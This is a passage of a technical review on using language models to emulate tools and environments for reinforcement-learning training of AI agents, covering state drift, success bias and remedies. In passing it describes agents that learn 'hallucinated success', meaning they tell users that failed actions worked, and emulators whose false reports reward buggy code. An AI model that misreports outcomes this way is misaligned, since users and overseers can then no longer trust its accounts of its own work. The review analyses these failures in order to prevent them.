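Both benchmarks supply a correct history for every item, so they don't measure how an emulator's mistakes compound. *EnvSimBench* (2026) also tests one step at a time, but it scores changes to the stored state separately from the text. Its labels come from programs, so the scoring doesn't rely on one language model to judge another's output.

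### Whether accuracy matters

Tang and colleagues consider consistent responses good enough for learning to call tools, as their weather example showed. The Qwen Team warns that invented search results may look convincing and that the agent may later treat them as true. Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of tasks.

Tang and colleagues' own results support their argument most clearly for the mechanics of tool calls, where the content of the tool responses matters least. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that hadn't yet been taught to follow instructions, entirely with emulated tools. Its scores rose from 8.4 to 83.9 and from 4.7 to 72.5 on the two single-turn parts of the Berkeley leaderboard, which mainly test whether a model writes the right call. On the multi-turn part, its score rose only from 0 to 7.9. On a test of customer-service tasks for an airline,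 a shop and a telephone company, it gained between 1 and 6 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. Long tasks are hard for a weak model under any training method, so these smaller gains don't prove that inaccurate responses held the agent back.

Evidence on whether a better emulator produces a better agent is mixed. Tang and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter emulator with one of 397 billion parameters. On multi-turn tasks, one agent's score fell from 46.4 to 41.3 with the larger emulator, while a smaller agent's rose from 35.6 to 37.9. The comparison is hard to interpret because the model used as the emulator also wrote the tasks, played the user and scored the attempts, and the larger model ran in a compressed form that may have reduced its quality.

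*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a clearer difference for everyday office tasks such as managing email, files and calendars. The team trained the same agent with two emulators, which scored 50.81 and 58.71 on AgentWorldBench. On one benchmark of such tasks, the agent's score rose from 65.4 to 66.7 with the weaker emulator and to 69.7 with the stronger one. On another, it stayed at about 48 with the weaker emulator and reached 55.0 with the stronger one. The comparison covers only one pair of emulators, but it suggests that fidelity matters more when the agent has to learn how applications behave.

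The Qwen Team's warning is plausible for questions about the real world, though the paper does not measure the effect experimentally. Training usually adjusts only the agent's own words, but the agent can still learn an invented fact if it repeats the fact in its answer and earns a reward for doing so. An invented side effect of a common medicine could cause trouble if the agent repeated it to users after training, while an invented weather report for one day in April probably would not. The team avoids the problem by having the emulator describe openly fictional worlds, whose facts the agent has no reason to apply to the real one.

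Invented responses are least acceptable in tasks with deterministic results. If an emulator reports that a buggy program has passed its tests, reinforcement learning rewards the agent for the bug. The problem is worse if the emulator's later responses are consistent with the false report, because the agent then sees no sign of the mistake.

Long and colleagues measured how misleading a consistent but inaccurate emulator can be. They ran an agent on 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with a prompted emulator in place of the game. The agent completed 97 percent of the tasks in emulation, but only 3 percent succeeded when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game. The same agent completed 93 percent when it played the real game from the start. In one case, the agent used a `put` command that the game doesn't support. The emulator's responses placed the object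 in its new location for the rest of the task, but in the real game the command did nothing and the agent was still holding the object. In a science game, success fell from 92.5 percent in emulation to 45 percent on replay. The researchers didn't train the agent on these attempts, but training that rewarded success in emulation would have reinforced the unsupported commands.

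## State lost between calls

An emulator that works only from the transcript stores no records, so it has to work out the current state again at every call. State drift occurs when it loses or alters a change that an earlier call should have made. For example, a flight the agent cancelled may reappear as active, or the agent may be able to open a file it deleted.

### Rebuilding the state at every call

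*EnvSimBench* points out that an emulator without a stored state does three jobs at once. It reconstructs the state from the history, determines what the new call changes, and writes the response. If $T$ is the service's rule for changing its state, the state after $t$ calls is

$$s_t = T(\dots T(T(s_0, c_1), c_2) \dots, c_t)$$

A real service applies $T$ once per call and stores the result. A transcript-only emulator has to work through the whole chain of calls each time, usually without the code for $T$ and often without the starting state $s_0$, so it may reach different answers from the same history.

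The model can track state more easily when the responses mention each change. The food-delivery cart described earlier worked well because the transcript contained the items, the prices and a confirmation of each removal. The silent deletion of `report.txt` is harder to track.

Side effects on a second record are even harder to track. In *EnvSimBench*, the tool `return_equipment` updates four fields and also creates a log entry. If the response only confirms the return, the transcript won't contain that entry. When the agent later requests the log, the emulator has to infer the entry from the earlier return.

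Shortening the history given to the emulator can hide even changes that earlier responses mention. Lee and colleagues give their emulator only the earlier calls to the same application, so a purchase in a shopping app might have no effect on the balance in a separate payment app. A judge model compares each response with the history and can send it back for correction, but if it has the same shortened history, it can't detect that the balance omits the purchase. Lee and colleagues also warn that a cache can return an outdated response when the agent repeats a read after changing the data.

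### How small errors add up

Suppose an emulator gets each state update right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that ten updates are all right is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

So about two thirds of such trajectories would contain at least one wrong update. To get all ten right 90 percent of the time, the emulator would need to be about 99 percent accurate on each.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult tasks, more than 35 percent of trajectories will be free of them. Some errors also do no harm, because no later call reads the wrong value or because a later call overwrites it. Others cause further errors. If the emulator records too low an account balance, for example, it may refuse a valid payment, which will then be missing from the next statement. The 35 percent is therefore an estimate of how many trajectories keep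 a perfect state, and the share still useful for training could be higher.

### Contradicting a state in the prompt

Putting the initial state in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the emulator's responses will be consistent with it. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 382 workplace tasks with emulated tools. The emulator's prompt contained the initial state as JSON, with notes on how the fields behave, for example that a hotel's remaining inventory falls after each booking. After that, changes to the state existed only in the conversation.

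Eight agents completed an average of 67.9 percent of the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the emulator, 63.4 percent with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3 percent with GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2 was the best agent under all three emulators, so skill at using tools doesn't imply skill at emulating them.

In one task, the agent had to discharge an emergency patient and move another patient into the vacated room. The GPT-5.2 emulator listed two empty rooms that weren't in the initial state. The agent used one of them and failed the task, but it could have avoided this by using the vacated room as instructed.

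The paper's other two examples are weaker evidence. In one, the agent asked for staff of tier 3 or higher, and the GPT-5.2 emulator left out a database specialist who was tier 2. The paper describes this as dropping a person from the environment. In the other, the emulator gave an order a 30-day return window and later refused the return because the deadline had passed. The paper calls this an invented rule, even though the window was in the earlier response.

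The low average with GPT-5.2 therefore can't be read as a measure of state drift. Hu and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash to create the tasks and check that they were solvable, which gave that emulator an advantage.

### Testing one update at a time

Researchers noticed early that language models struggle to simulate actions that change the state. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text games, and the best score on non-trivial changes was 59.9 percent. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 73.9 percent on the same data when the state stayed the same and 51.6 percent when it changed.

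*EnvSimBench* applies this comparison to tool calls. Its 400 samples come from 167 environments written in ordinary code, such as a fund management system and a login service. A GPT-4o-mini agent made calls in these environments, and for each call a program recorded the response and the complete state before and after.

For each sample, the model under test receives the state before the call, the call and the tool's code. It writes the response and a list of changes, each adding, modifying or deleting a value at a particular place in the state. A program applies the list to the old state and computes two scores. Feedback Match is the share of responses identical to the real ones, and Config Match is the share of resulting states identical to the real ones.

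This is easier than emulating a tool from the transcript alone, without its state or code. Each sample starts from a correct state, so errors don't accumulate, and a wrong answer can't come from omitting the effects of an earlier call.

The table shows the results, in percent, for the 100 samples in which the state stayed the same and the 300 in which it changed.

| Model | Feedback Match, no change | Config Match, no change | Feedback Match, change | Config Match, change |
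|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 83 | 100 | 64.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71 | 100 | 75.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78 | 100 | 72.7 | 22.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 68 | 99 | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| GLM-5 | 77 | 100 | 81.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 99 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 | 100 | 68.7 | 10.0 |

All seven models scored 99 or 100 percent on Config Match when nothing changed, and between 10 and 23 percent when something changed. The high scores are less impressive because the correct answer in those samples is an empty list. A program that always returned an empty list would score 25 percent on the whole benchmark, compared with 32.5 to 42.3 percent for the seven models.

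Claude and MiniMax scored low on Feedback Match for a simpler reason. Both often returned only the message inside a response, such as "Security not found", without the surrounding JSON. Exact matching counts this as an error even when the message is right.

### Correct responses with a wrong state

State errors are hardest to notice when the model's response is correct. *EnvSimBench* examined the samples with at least three state changes in which a model got the state wrong. For DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the response still matched the real one exactly in 50 to 64 percent of these failures. An agent in training would see no sign of the error until a later call read the incorrect record.

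The exact share is uncertain because the paper's more detailed breakdown doesn't fully agree with this range. In that breakdown, the four models' shares for samples with three to six changes range from 23 to 90 percent, and all but one of the sixteen values are at least 58 percent. Matching responses were common among the failures by either count.

In one sample, the agent calls `verify_otp` to check a one-time password. The call should mark the user as verified, record the time, update the attempt count, mark the password as used and update the session. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right response, but none produced the right state. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM failed to mark the user as verified. If one of them continued from its own record, it might refuse the next step because the user isn't verified, even though it had just confirmed the password. GPT-5.4 listed no changes, which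 would leave the password usable a second time.

Models are especially likely to lose new records. Among their failed answers for calls that should have made at least three changes, including an addition to the state, 68 to 79 percent omitted the addition. In the `return_equipment` sample, only GPT-5.4 got all four main fields right. Four other models wrote the same plausible status, which doesn't appear in the tool's code.

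Storing the state correctly isn't enough, because models can also ignore state that is in the prompt. One prompt showed that task T-002 was "in progress", and the agent asked to mark it as completed. DeepSeek's response was that the task was already completed, while MiniMax's was that the task couldn't be found. The researchers suspect that the models' general knowledge of task-management software overrode the information in the prompt.

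### How far to trust the numbers

Exact matching makes some samples impossible to pass, because a model can't tell from a tool's code what time the tool will record. On `verify_otp`, Qwen identified all five changes but was marked wrong because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. This error is much less serious than failing to record that the one-time password has been used.

Values of this kind appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failures with at least three changes. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 samples in this range right, or 19 percent. If such a value were the only error in each failure where one appears, correcting these values would raise its score to about 42 percent, which is a rough upper limit. The clock could account for a large part of the gap, but GPT-5.4 would still fail more than half of these samples.

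The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In the main benchmark, Config Match ranged from 36 to 72 percent for one change and from 0 to 4 percent for five, but several models scored between 31 and 50 percent for seven. Many of the larger updates repeat one simple change. For example, blocking a property's calendar for ten days adds ten nearly identical entries, and a model that recognizes the pattern can list them all. The five changes in `verify_otp`, however, each require separate reasoning.

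Only 20 samples test failed calls, and some groups with many changes have as few as four samples, so a single answer can move their scores by 25 percentage points. The researchers therefore built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. Results on this set confirmed that scores fall sharply but unevenly as the number of changes grows. The models scored 53 to 81 percent with one change, 22 to 39 percent with two, 1 to 6 percent with five and 6 to 24 percent with seven.

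The averages in the table also depend on the mix of samples. Half the benchmark consists of calls with three to six changes, because the researchers wanted to study these closely. An ordinary training run may contain many more reads and simple updates, which would lower its error rate. But errors can still accumulate over a series of simple updates. The best result for any call that changed the state was Gemini's 81 percent on single changes in the larger set. At that rate, ten independent updates would all be right about 12 percent of the time.

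The main results come from models run without extended reasoning, which might seem unfair because the task resembles running code by hand. With reasoning, Config Match for changed states was between 19.0 and 24.7 percent. DeepSeek improved from 10 to 19 percent, but most of the others barely changed. Claude's Feedback Match rose from 12 to 61 percent on the same samples, so its earlier low score is weak evidence about its ability to write a correct response.

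GPT-6 Astra's large lead on GlobeBench suggests that newer models may do better. *EnvSimBench* also reports that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model raised its overall Config Match to 45.3 percent, slightly above the best of the seven.

### Letting a second model keep the state

A straightforward remedy is to write the state down after each call. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe StateGen, a system from PayPal that generates training conversations. It starts from a structured record of facts such as account balances and transactions. Two language models then handle each call:

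$$\hat{o}_t \sim \text{Model}_{\text{tool}}(\hat{s}_{t-1}, c_t) \qquad\qquad \hat{s}_t = \text{Model}_{\text{state}}(\hat{s}_{t-1}, c_t, \hat{o}_t)$$

One model writes the response using the current record and instructions for the tool, and the other updates the record. The record may contain only facts it held at the start and facts created by a call with permission to write data. *Gecko* also has a language model rewrite a JSON record of the state after each call.

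With this design, a deleted transaction can disappear from the record at once, so the emulator doesn't need to find the deletion in a long transcript. But the response comes before the update. If the tool model invents a transaction while answering a read, the state model must either break the rule by adding it to the record or leave it out, in which case the next read may contradict the response the agent has already received.

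The evidence for StateGen is indirect. Khedar and colleagues report a score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls, parameters and results across 49,331 conversations. However, this score is for the agent's behaviour, and it comes from a language-model judge that wasn't calibrated against human ratings. The paper doesn't compare the system with a version without the state model, so the score can't show how much drift that model prevents. Khedar and colleagues also acknowledge that the state model is "still an LLM, not a database" and may make mistakes when an update affects several records, which is the kind of update *EnvSimBench* found hardest.

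### Trace2Env

Trace2Env, the system that Long and colleagues propose for services known only from recordings, uses ordinary code to check each change before saving it.

Before emulation begins, a language model turns the recordings into a "worldbook", a reference on how the environment behaves. The worldbook lists the possible actions and the kinds of facts that can change. It also contains recorded calls with their original responses, and rules inferred from them, each linked to the recordings that support it. The command-line worldbook draws on 20 recorded trajectories with 334 turns and describes 15 actions and 29 state fields, including a map of files, the installed programs and the current folder.

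The worldbook stays fixed, while each new session gets its own state and its own memory of earlier calls and responses. The separation matters because a recording may show how the command line displays a file, but not that the same file exists in the new session. If the session's state has no entry for a file, the system treats the file's existence as unknown instead of assuming it doesn't exist.

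When a call arrives, the program retrieves similar recordings and labels each one by how safely the emulator can use it. Some can support specific facts, others require caution, and some only show the right format. The emulator can then make up to eight requests per call for more rules, recordings or session facts.

Next, the emulator proposes a response and a list of state changes. For the command that deletes `report.txt`, the response would be empty and the list would contain the file's removal. The program applies the changes to a copy of the state and checks that each field exists and can be changed, that each new value has the right type, and that the result breaks no known constraint.

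If the proposal passes the checks, the program saves the changes and returns the response to the agent. When the agent later tries to read `report.txt`, the file is missing from the saved state. The checks catch malformed and forbidden changes, but they have no general way to detect a valid change that is wrong, such as removing the wrong file.

A rejected proposal can also make the response inconsistent with the state. By default, Trace2Env discards the proposed changes but keeps the proposed response, so the agent could read that an operation succeeded even though the state did not change. A strict setting records a failure instead.

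### What the stored state contributes

Long and colleagues tested single responses in seven environments, four of them from AgentWorldBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the emulator, the average score rose from 69.5 with an ordinary prompt to 75.9 with Trace2Env. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it rose from 68.7 to 75.8.

Most of this gain came from the recordings. Simply pasting worldbook material into the prompt gave averages of 74.4 and 74.9. On the command line, removing state tracking from the full system lowered the score by only 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78, so the true effect could be close to zero. However, stored state has little chance to help in this test because each item supplies a correct history from the real environment.

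One example shows how stored state can help. An agent installed the Python package `pandas` after installing another package earlier in the session, so the correct response depended on which of its dependencies were already present. Trace2Env had kept a list of installed packages from the earlier output, and a recording from another task showed which other packages are normally installed with `pandas`. Given both, the emulator correctly named all three newly installed packages and their versions. With an ordinary prompt, it named only `pandas` and gave the wrong version.

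Replaying whole trajectories is a better test of drift. In ALFWorld, the household game, only 3 percent of tasks succeeded on replay when the agent practised with an ordinary prompted emulator, compared with 85 percent when it practised with Trace2Env. In the science game, the figure rose from 45 to 60 percent. Success inside the ALFWorld emulation fell from 97 to 88 percent because Trace2Env rejected more of the actions that the real game would reject.

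This helped the agent in the task with the unsupported `put` command. Trace2Env returned a message that nothing had happened and kept the object in the agent's inventory. The agent then checked its inventory, asked for help, found the valid `move` command and finished the task. The same actions worked in the real game.

The improvement may come more from knowledge of the game than from stored state, because the worldbook contains recordings of invalid commands. Long and colleagues don't report a replay test with the worldbook but without the stored state, so the two effects are hard to separate.

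Results from trained emulators support the same conclusion. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on tens of thousands of game trajectories. These emulators kept no separate record of the state, though in ALFWorld and the science game they received a full description of the starting situation. The researchers divided the success rate on replay by the success rate in the real game. Averaged over seven agents, this ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld and 0.91 in the science game for the Qwen-based emulator. By the same measure, Trace2Env scored 0.91 and 0.71.

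A transcript can be enough to track state when an emulator knows the rules well. The Qwen-based emulator predicted 99.87 percent of ALFWorld responses exactly. At that accuracy, about 97 percent of trajectories would have no errors over 21 turns, the average length of the ALFWorld recordings Long and colleagues used. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with a much wider range of products and search results, the emulator's accuracy was 79 percent and the replay ratio fell to 0.67.

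Trace2Env is also expensive for large-scale training. On the command line, each response took five model calls and cost about 19 cents, compared with one call and about 4 cents for an ordinary prompt. At these prices, 1.3 million rounds of reinforcement learning would cost roughly $240,000 instead of $52,000. A lighter version without the repeated lookups kept about 80 percent of the gain in single-response scores for about 5 cents per response.

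### Moving the state into a database

Developers can avoid most state drift by having a language model write the environment's code once and then running that code during training. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this, called Agent World Model. From a short description such as "an online shopping platform", GPT-5 writes tasks, a database structure, sample records and the Python code for each tool. If something fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again.

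The researchers produced 1,000 environments this way for about 57 cents each. On average, an environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. It stores its state in a SQLite database. When an agent cancels an order, the tool's code changes the order's row, and every later call reads the same row. Many identical copies of an environment can also be started, so all attempts in a GRPO group begin from the same state. *MCP-Persona* uses a similar design, but a language model writes the tools from recorded calls, and a separate module saves and loads their data.

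Generated code also has bugs. In a sample of 100 environments, one judge model found bugs in 74 percent and estimated that they blocked 14.0 percent of the tasks, while a second found bugs in 83 percent and estimated that they blocked 11.5 percent. During training, about 4 percent of attempts ended in an environment error. But a bug in code is likely to affect every attempt in the same way, while an emulator may make a different mistake each time. Developers can also find the faulty line and correct it.

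Wang and colleagues trained agents of three sizes in these environments and compared them with agents trained on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 as the emulator. The table shows their scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Agent size | Overall, emulator | Overall, database | Multi-turn, emulator | Multi-turn, database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 55.5 | 64.5 | 37.8 | 38.0 |
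| 8 billion parameters | 52.5 | 65.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 14 billion parameters | 67.7 | 70.2 | 52.4 | 51.9 |

The database agents scored higher overall, which the researchers attribute to more consistent state changes. But consistent state should matter most in multi-turn tasks, where the difference was small and in one case the database agents scored lower. Most of the improvement came from single-turn tasks, where state has little time to drift.

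Better rewards may explain more of the difference. After each attempt, a program compares the database with its state before the attempt and gives the result to a judge model. When the researchers removed this comparison and let the judge see only the trajectory, overall scores in the database environments fell to 51.9, 55.5 and 65.4, close to those of the emulator group. A database therefore gives the judge evidence of what the agent changed, in addition to preserving the effects of earlier calls.

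This approach works best for services that mainly create, read, update and delete records. Wang and colleagues chose such services and excluded sites that mainly provide information. A database of about 130 sample records is enough to emulate a small shop but not a web search engine.

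## Missing errors and overly helpful responses

An emulator that keeps track of every earlier call can still show success bias, the tendency to report success where the real tool would return an error or nothing. Suppose an agent tries to refund an order that belongs to another customer. A real shop's server would reject the request because the agent has no permission to access that account. An emulator with no record of who owns the order may report that the refund went through.

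### What real services return

Real software often gives an agent less than it asked for. The table lists common cases that an emulator can easily leave out.

| Real response | Example | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Permission failure | The account can read a file but not edit it | Ask for access instead of retrying |
| Rate limit | A search service accepts 100 queries a minute | Wait, or search less often |
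| Timeout | A payment request gets no reply | Check whether the payment went through before sending it again |
| Empty result | No flight matches the date | Tell the user or widen the search |
| Partial completion | Eight of ten invitations go out | Find the two that failed and resend them |
| Pagination | The server returns 50 of 430 orders and a link to the next page | Fetch the other pages before counting |
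| Terse error code | The server returns "400" and no explanation | Compare the call with the documentation |

An emulator can't predict a timeout from the transcript, because timeouts depend on the network and on other people's traffic. Pagination requires a long list, and it is easier for an emulator to invent five orders than 430. An agent that never encountered a second page in training may report the 50 orders on the first page as the total.

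### How often emulators report false success

Direct measurements are scarce. The clearest comes from GlobeBench, where the correct response to 155 of the 1,632 items is an error or a refusal. Saban and colleagues found that their 20 models predicted success in 6.58 percent of 3,100 attempts at these items. The models made the opposite mistake less often, predicting an error in 1.21 percent of attempts where the real action succeeded.

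One false success comes from a game with a limit on crafting. Earlier turns had used up the limit, so the game returned "banana is full; crafting quota exceeded". Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the agent had crafted another charge. The prediction is reasonable given only the last action, but it doesn't account for the limit set eleven turns earlier. Thirteen of the 20 models got this item right.

The 6.58 percent figure is probably too low for an ordinary training run, because Saban and colleagues kept only items whose history contains all the facts that decide the outcome. Each history also shows at least six earlier responses from the same software. In 89 of the 155 items, the final call names something that doesn't exist, usually a file name recombined from parts of real ones. A model can detect this by searching the transcript, but in an ordinary run it can't detect an error caused by something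 the transcript never mentions, such as a locked account.

Recognizing a failure is also easier than reporting it correctly. The models gave the right error in 53 percent of attempts. In about 40 percent, they neither gave the right error nor clearly predicted success, and some of these attempts were refusals by Claude models. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 94 percent of the errors right. Training a model to emulate environments doesn't guarantee realistic failures. The smaller Qwen emulator got only 30 percent of the errors right, and it passed only 11 of 112 items that test whether an environment fails exactly when it should, compared with a median of 61.5 for the general-purpose models.

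Emulators can also refuse too often. In one group of 76 long items about access to shared resources, 17 of the 20 models rejected at least one request as out of date when the real software had not. An agent trained on such refusals may learn to avoid an action that works.

The problem can be much larger when the emulator lacks the rules. In Long and colleagues' replay test, almost none of the household tasks completed in emulation succeeded in the real game, though false success in emulation may not explain every failure.

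### Why emulators let calls succeed

Missing information is the best-supported cause. *EnvSimBench* includes 20 calls that fail, and it supplies the stored state and the tool's code for each. All seven models correctly left the state unchanged in all 20, but the error messages are better evidence because an empty list of changes is an easy answer. Six of the models reproduced the real message exactly in 80 to 95 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 percent, again mainly because it left out the surrounding JSON. Twenty samples allow only a rough estimate, but a strong bias toward success would have produced far lower scores.

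A result from the board game Diplomacy fits the same explanation. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent made plans in a game simulated by a language model, and the researchers replayed its orders in the real game engine. When the language model didn't know the other players' moves, the plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were in the real engine. An opponent's hidden move plays much the same role as a hidden record in a database.

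Missing information can produce success bias even in a model with accurate general knowledge. Suppose 5 percent of refunds fail because of a lock that the transcript doesn't mention. A model that always writes the most likely response will report success every time, even if its estimate of the failure rate is exact. Sampling at a higher temperature can restore the correct failure rate, but the failures will occur on random calls. In a GRPO group, one attempt might then fail and another succeed after the same call, and the agent would have nothing to learn from the difference.

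Prompts can make the emulator even more likely to report success. In Li and colleagues' airline prompt, the phrase "reasonable results" suggests a customer record more than a message that no such customer exists. Their office prompt asks for "realistic execution results" for any permitted action, which allows failures but doesn't specify when they should occur.

The recordings that guide emulators also overrepresent success. When generating whole conversations for supervised training, Li and colleagues discard example recordings in which the agent didn't complete the task. The Qwen Team built its prompts for emulated tool servers only from recordings that passed an automatic check. These filters apply to whole tasks, so the remaining recordings can still contain failed calls from which the agent recovered. The filters are more likely to remove requests that the service could never fulfil,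 such as booking a seat on a full flight. To train the emulator itself, the Qwen Team also collected public recordings, partly because these contain rare API errors.

General-purpose models may also be too agreeable, since their developers train them to help users. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to be a helpful assistant can make it worse at simulating people in social science experiments. They suggest that this may explain why GPT-4 was more trusting than human participants in one study. Their argument is about simulating people, so it supports the same explanation for simulated tools only by analogy. A direct test would compare the same model's false successes before and after its training as an assistant.

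Success bias is most harmful when the reward depends on individual responses. Under PhGPO's scoring, for example, an agent scores one point higher than it should if the emulator approves a call that the real tool would reject.

### Errors that explain too much

Even when an emulator correctly reports a failure, it may help the agent more than the real tool would. Li and colleagues describe a case from OfficeBench, a set of tasks with calendars, documents and email. An agent tried to book an event at an unsuitable time. The real environment returned a short, fixed failure message. The emulator instead returned an explanation that the event overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent changed its plan and earned the reward.

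Such explanations can help during training. An agent that sees only "failed" may try the same time slot again or give up, and if all attempts in a GRPO group fail, the agent learns nothing from the task. An explanation makes it more likely that some attempts will succeed. Training then rewards the agent for choosing a free slot, which is useful whatever the error message says.

The agent may learn to rely on the explanation. A careful assistant would read the calendar before booking anything, but with an emulator that explains conflicts, the agent can save a call by booking first and letting the emulator identify any conflict. The real calendar returns a fixed message that won't show the agent what to change. The explanation could also be wrong. If the emulator had invented the lunch break, the agent would have learned to work around a conflict that didn't exist in the real calendar.

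Li and colleagues found no overall harm. After training with the emulator, their agent completed 64.7 percent of tasks involving two applications and 34.5 percent of those involving three, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 percent after training in the real environment. They suggest that richer feedback helped, but their only evidence is a single example. The emulator's other responses also differed from the real environment's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the error messages.

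A better test would change only the wording of the error. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small agents repeat a call they have just seen fail, and its environment is suited to this test. The environment's twelve office tools run as ordinary code and can describe the same failure at three levels of detail. For one fixed action, the environment can also report failure, report success or return nothing. The repeated calls are also a warning that an agent may see an error and still not act on it.

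Developers can also train a model to write helpful errors without giving away the answer. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) tested such a model on 200 failed attempts from its original subject areas and 200 from two new ones, online orders and calendars. A judge model rated whether each message located the fault, whether the agent could act on it, and whether it avoided revealing the correct call. On the last criterion, the messages averaged 4.88 out of 5 in the original areas and 4.83 in the new ones. None of the ratings measures whether a real tool would give as much help, so a high-scoring message can still train the agent to expect more help than it will get.

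Prompted emulators can also make errors too vague. *MCP-Persona* found that its baseline emulator returned generic error templates, while the real servers used specific codes in a specific format. The paper's own tools, which run as code, scored roughly three times as high as the baseline on text similarity to the real responses. An agent trained on the templates might not recognize the real code for an expired login, and so might not log in again.

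### Checking arguments before writing a response

One remedy is to decide whether a call is valid before the emulator writes any data. *Gecko* does this in two stages. Ordinary code first checks that the tool exists, that the call has all the required arguments and no unsupported ones, and that each value has the right type. It also checks values against any range, list of allowed values or format in the tool's specification. Any violation produces an error message, and no model writes a normal response.

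A language model then looks for mistakes that the formal specification doesn't cover. For example, the tool `get_stock_price` takes text, so the code accepts "Apple Inc." as an argument. But the tool's written description asks for a ticker symbol, which in this case is "AAPL". The model compares the argument with the description and returns an error. Only a call that passes both stages reaches the model that writes responses.

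The researchers tested the checks on single calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with three different models in the second stage.

| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calls accepted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Formal errors caught | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors of meaning caught | 71% | 69% | 63% |

The checks rejected no correct calls in this test, so they didn't replace success bias with false errors. A 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as GPT-4o, which matters when a training run needs millions of checks. But the checks missed about a third of the errors of meaning, and the emulator could then return a believable stock price for a call that the real tool would reject.

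*Gecko* lets an agent rehearse a task with emulated tools before using the real ones, but it doesn't train the agent. Removing its argument checks lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and the effect on training could be larger or smaller. The checks also catch only errors in the call itself. A well-formed request to cancel someone else's booking would pass, and the model emulating the tool would have no ownership records to show that it should fail.

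### Scheduling faults in advance

Faults such as timeouts and server crashes don't depend on the content of a call, so a program can add them without using the emulator. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, has an experimental feature that does this. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, a program intercepts each call and checks a list of prepared faults. If one applies, the program returns it immediately. Otherwise, a language model writes a response, or the real tool runs if the developer hasn't set up an emulated version.

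A developer can tie a fault to particular arguments, so that a request for item `ITEM-404` always returns "Item not found". Faults can also occur at random with a chosen probability, and a fixed random seed makes them repeatable. The program can delay a prepared response by up to two minutes to imitate a slow server. In one example, an inventory tool always reports that one product is out of stock and fails 20 percent of the time for all others. If those failures are independent, an agent that checks ten of the other products has an 89 percent chance of encountering at least one failure.

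ADK also handles one kind of missing record. Its language model identifies which tools depend on one another, for example that `get_order` needs an order number from `create_order`. The system stores each number it issues and returns a "not found" error when a requested number isn't stored, so the error doesn't depend on what the model predicts is likely.

Google designed the feature for testing agents, and using it in training would raise further problems. A random fault that affects only some attempts in a GRPO group distorts their rewards, just as a real outage would. Tying the fault to the call's arguments is fairer because every attempt that makes the same call gets the same error. Simulated timeouts are also simpler than real ones. A prepared fault replaces the emulated response, so an emulated payment that times out never takes place, whereas a real payment may go through even though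 the confirmation is lost. An agent that always retries would do well in the simulation but could charge a real customer twice.

*PALADIN* (2025) uses injected failures to measure how well agents recover. Its environment returns either a successful output or a failure, and records what the agent tries next. A model then scores the attempt under guidelines that prohibit behaviours such as "hallucinated success". This matters for training with biased emulators, because an agent that has rarely seen a tool fail has had little practice telling the user that something didn't work.

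### Instructions to withhold or fail

A developer can also instruct the emulator to write specific failures itself. In the earlier example of a computer with two gigabytes of free disk space, the instruction requires the installation to fail. Afterwards, the list of downloaded packages must still include the file, and a disk check must show that the temporary folder is full. The agent can therefore investigate the failure and find evidence that fits it, which a random error message wouldn't provide.

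The Qwen Team tested this approach on emulated tool servers. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro first solved tasks on real servers, and the team turned each verified recording into a prompt for its largest emulator. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the prompt has three parts. The initial state gives the tool specifications and server settings. A summary describes what the agent can't see, such as database contents, permissions and which services are available. The control instructions specify how the emulator should respond at each turn, which can include occasional API errors, results split across pages, missing intermediate results or batch operations that only partly succeed.

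The team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with and without the control instructions, then tested both versions on two benchmarks that use real tools. Tool Decathlon has long tasks across 32 applications, and MCPMark has 127 tasks on several kinds of server. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Test | Before training | Emulator without control | Emulator with control |
|---|---|---|---|
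| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark, average | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| MCPMark, files | 16.7 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| MCPMark, PostgreSQL databases | 28.6 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
| MCPMark, Notion workspaces | 25.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 |
| MCPMark, GitHub | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| MCPMark, WebArena websites | 33.3 | 28.6 | 38.1 |
| MCPMark, Playwright browser | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

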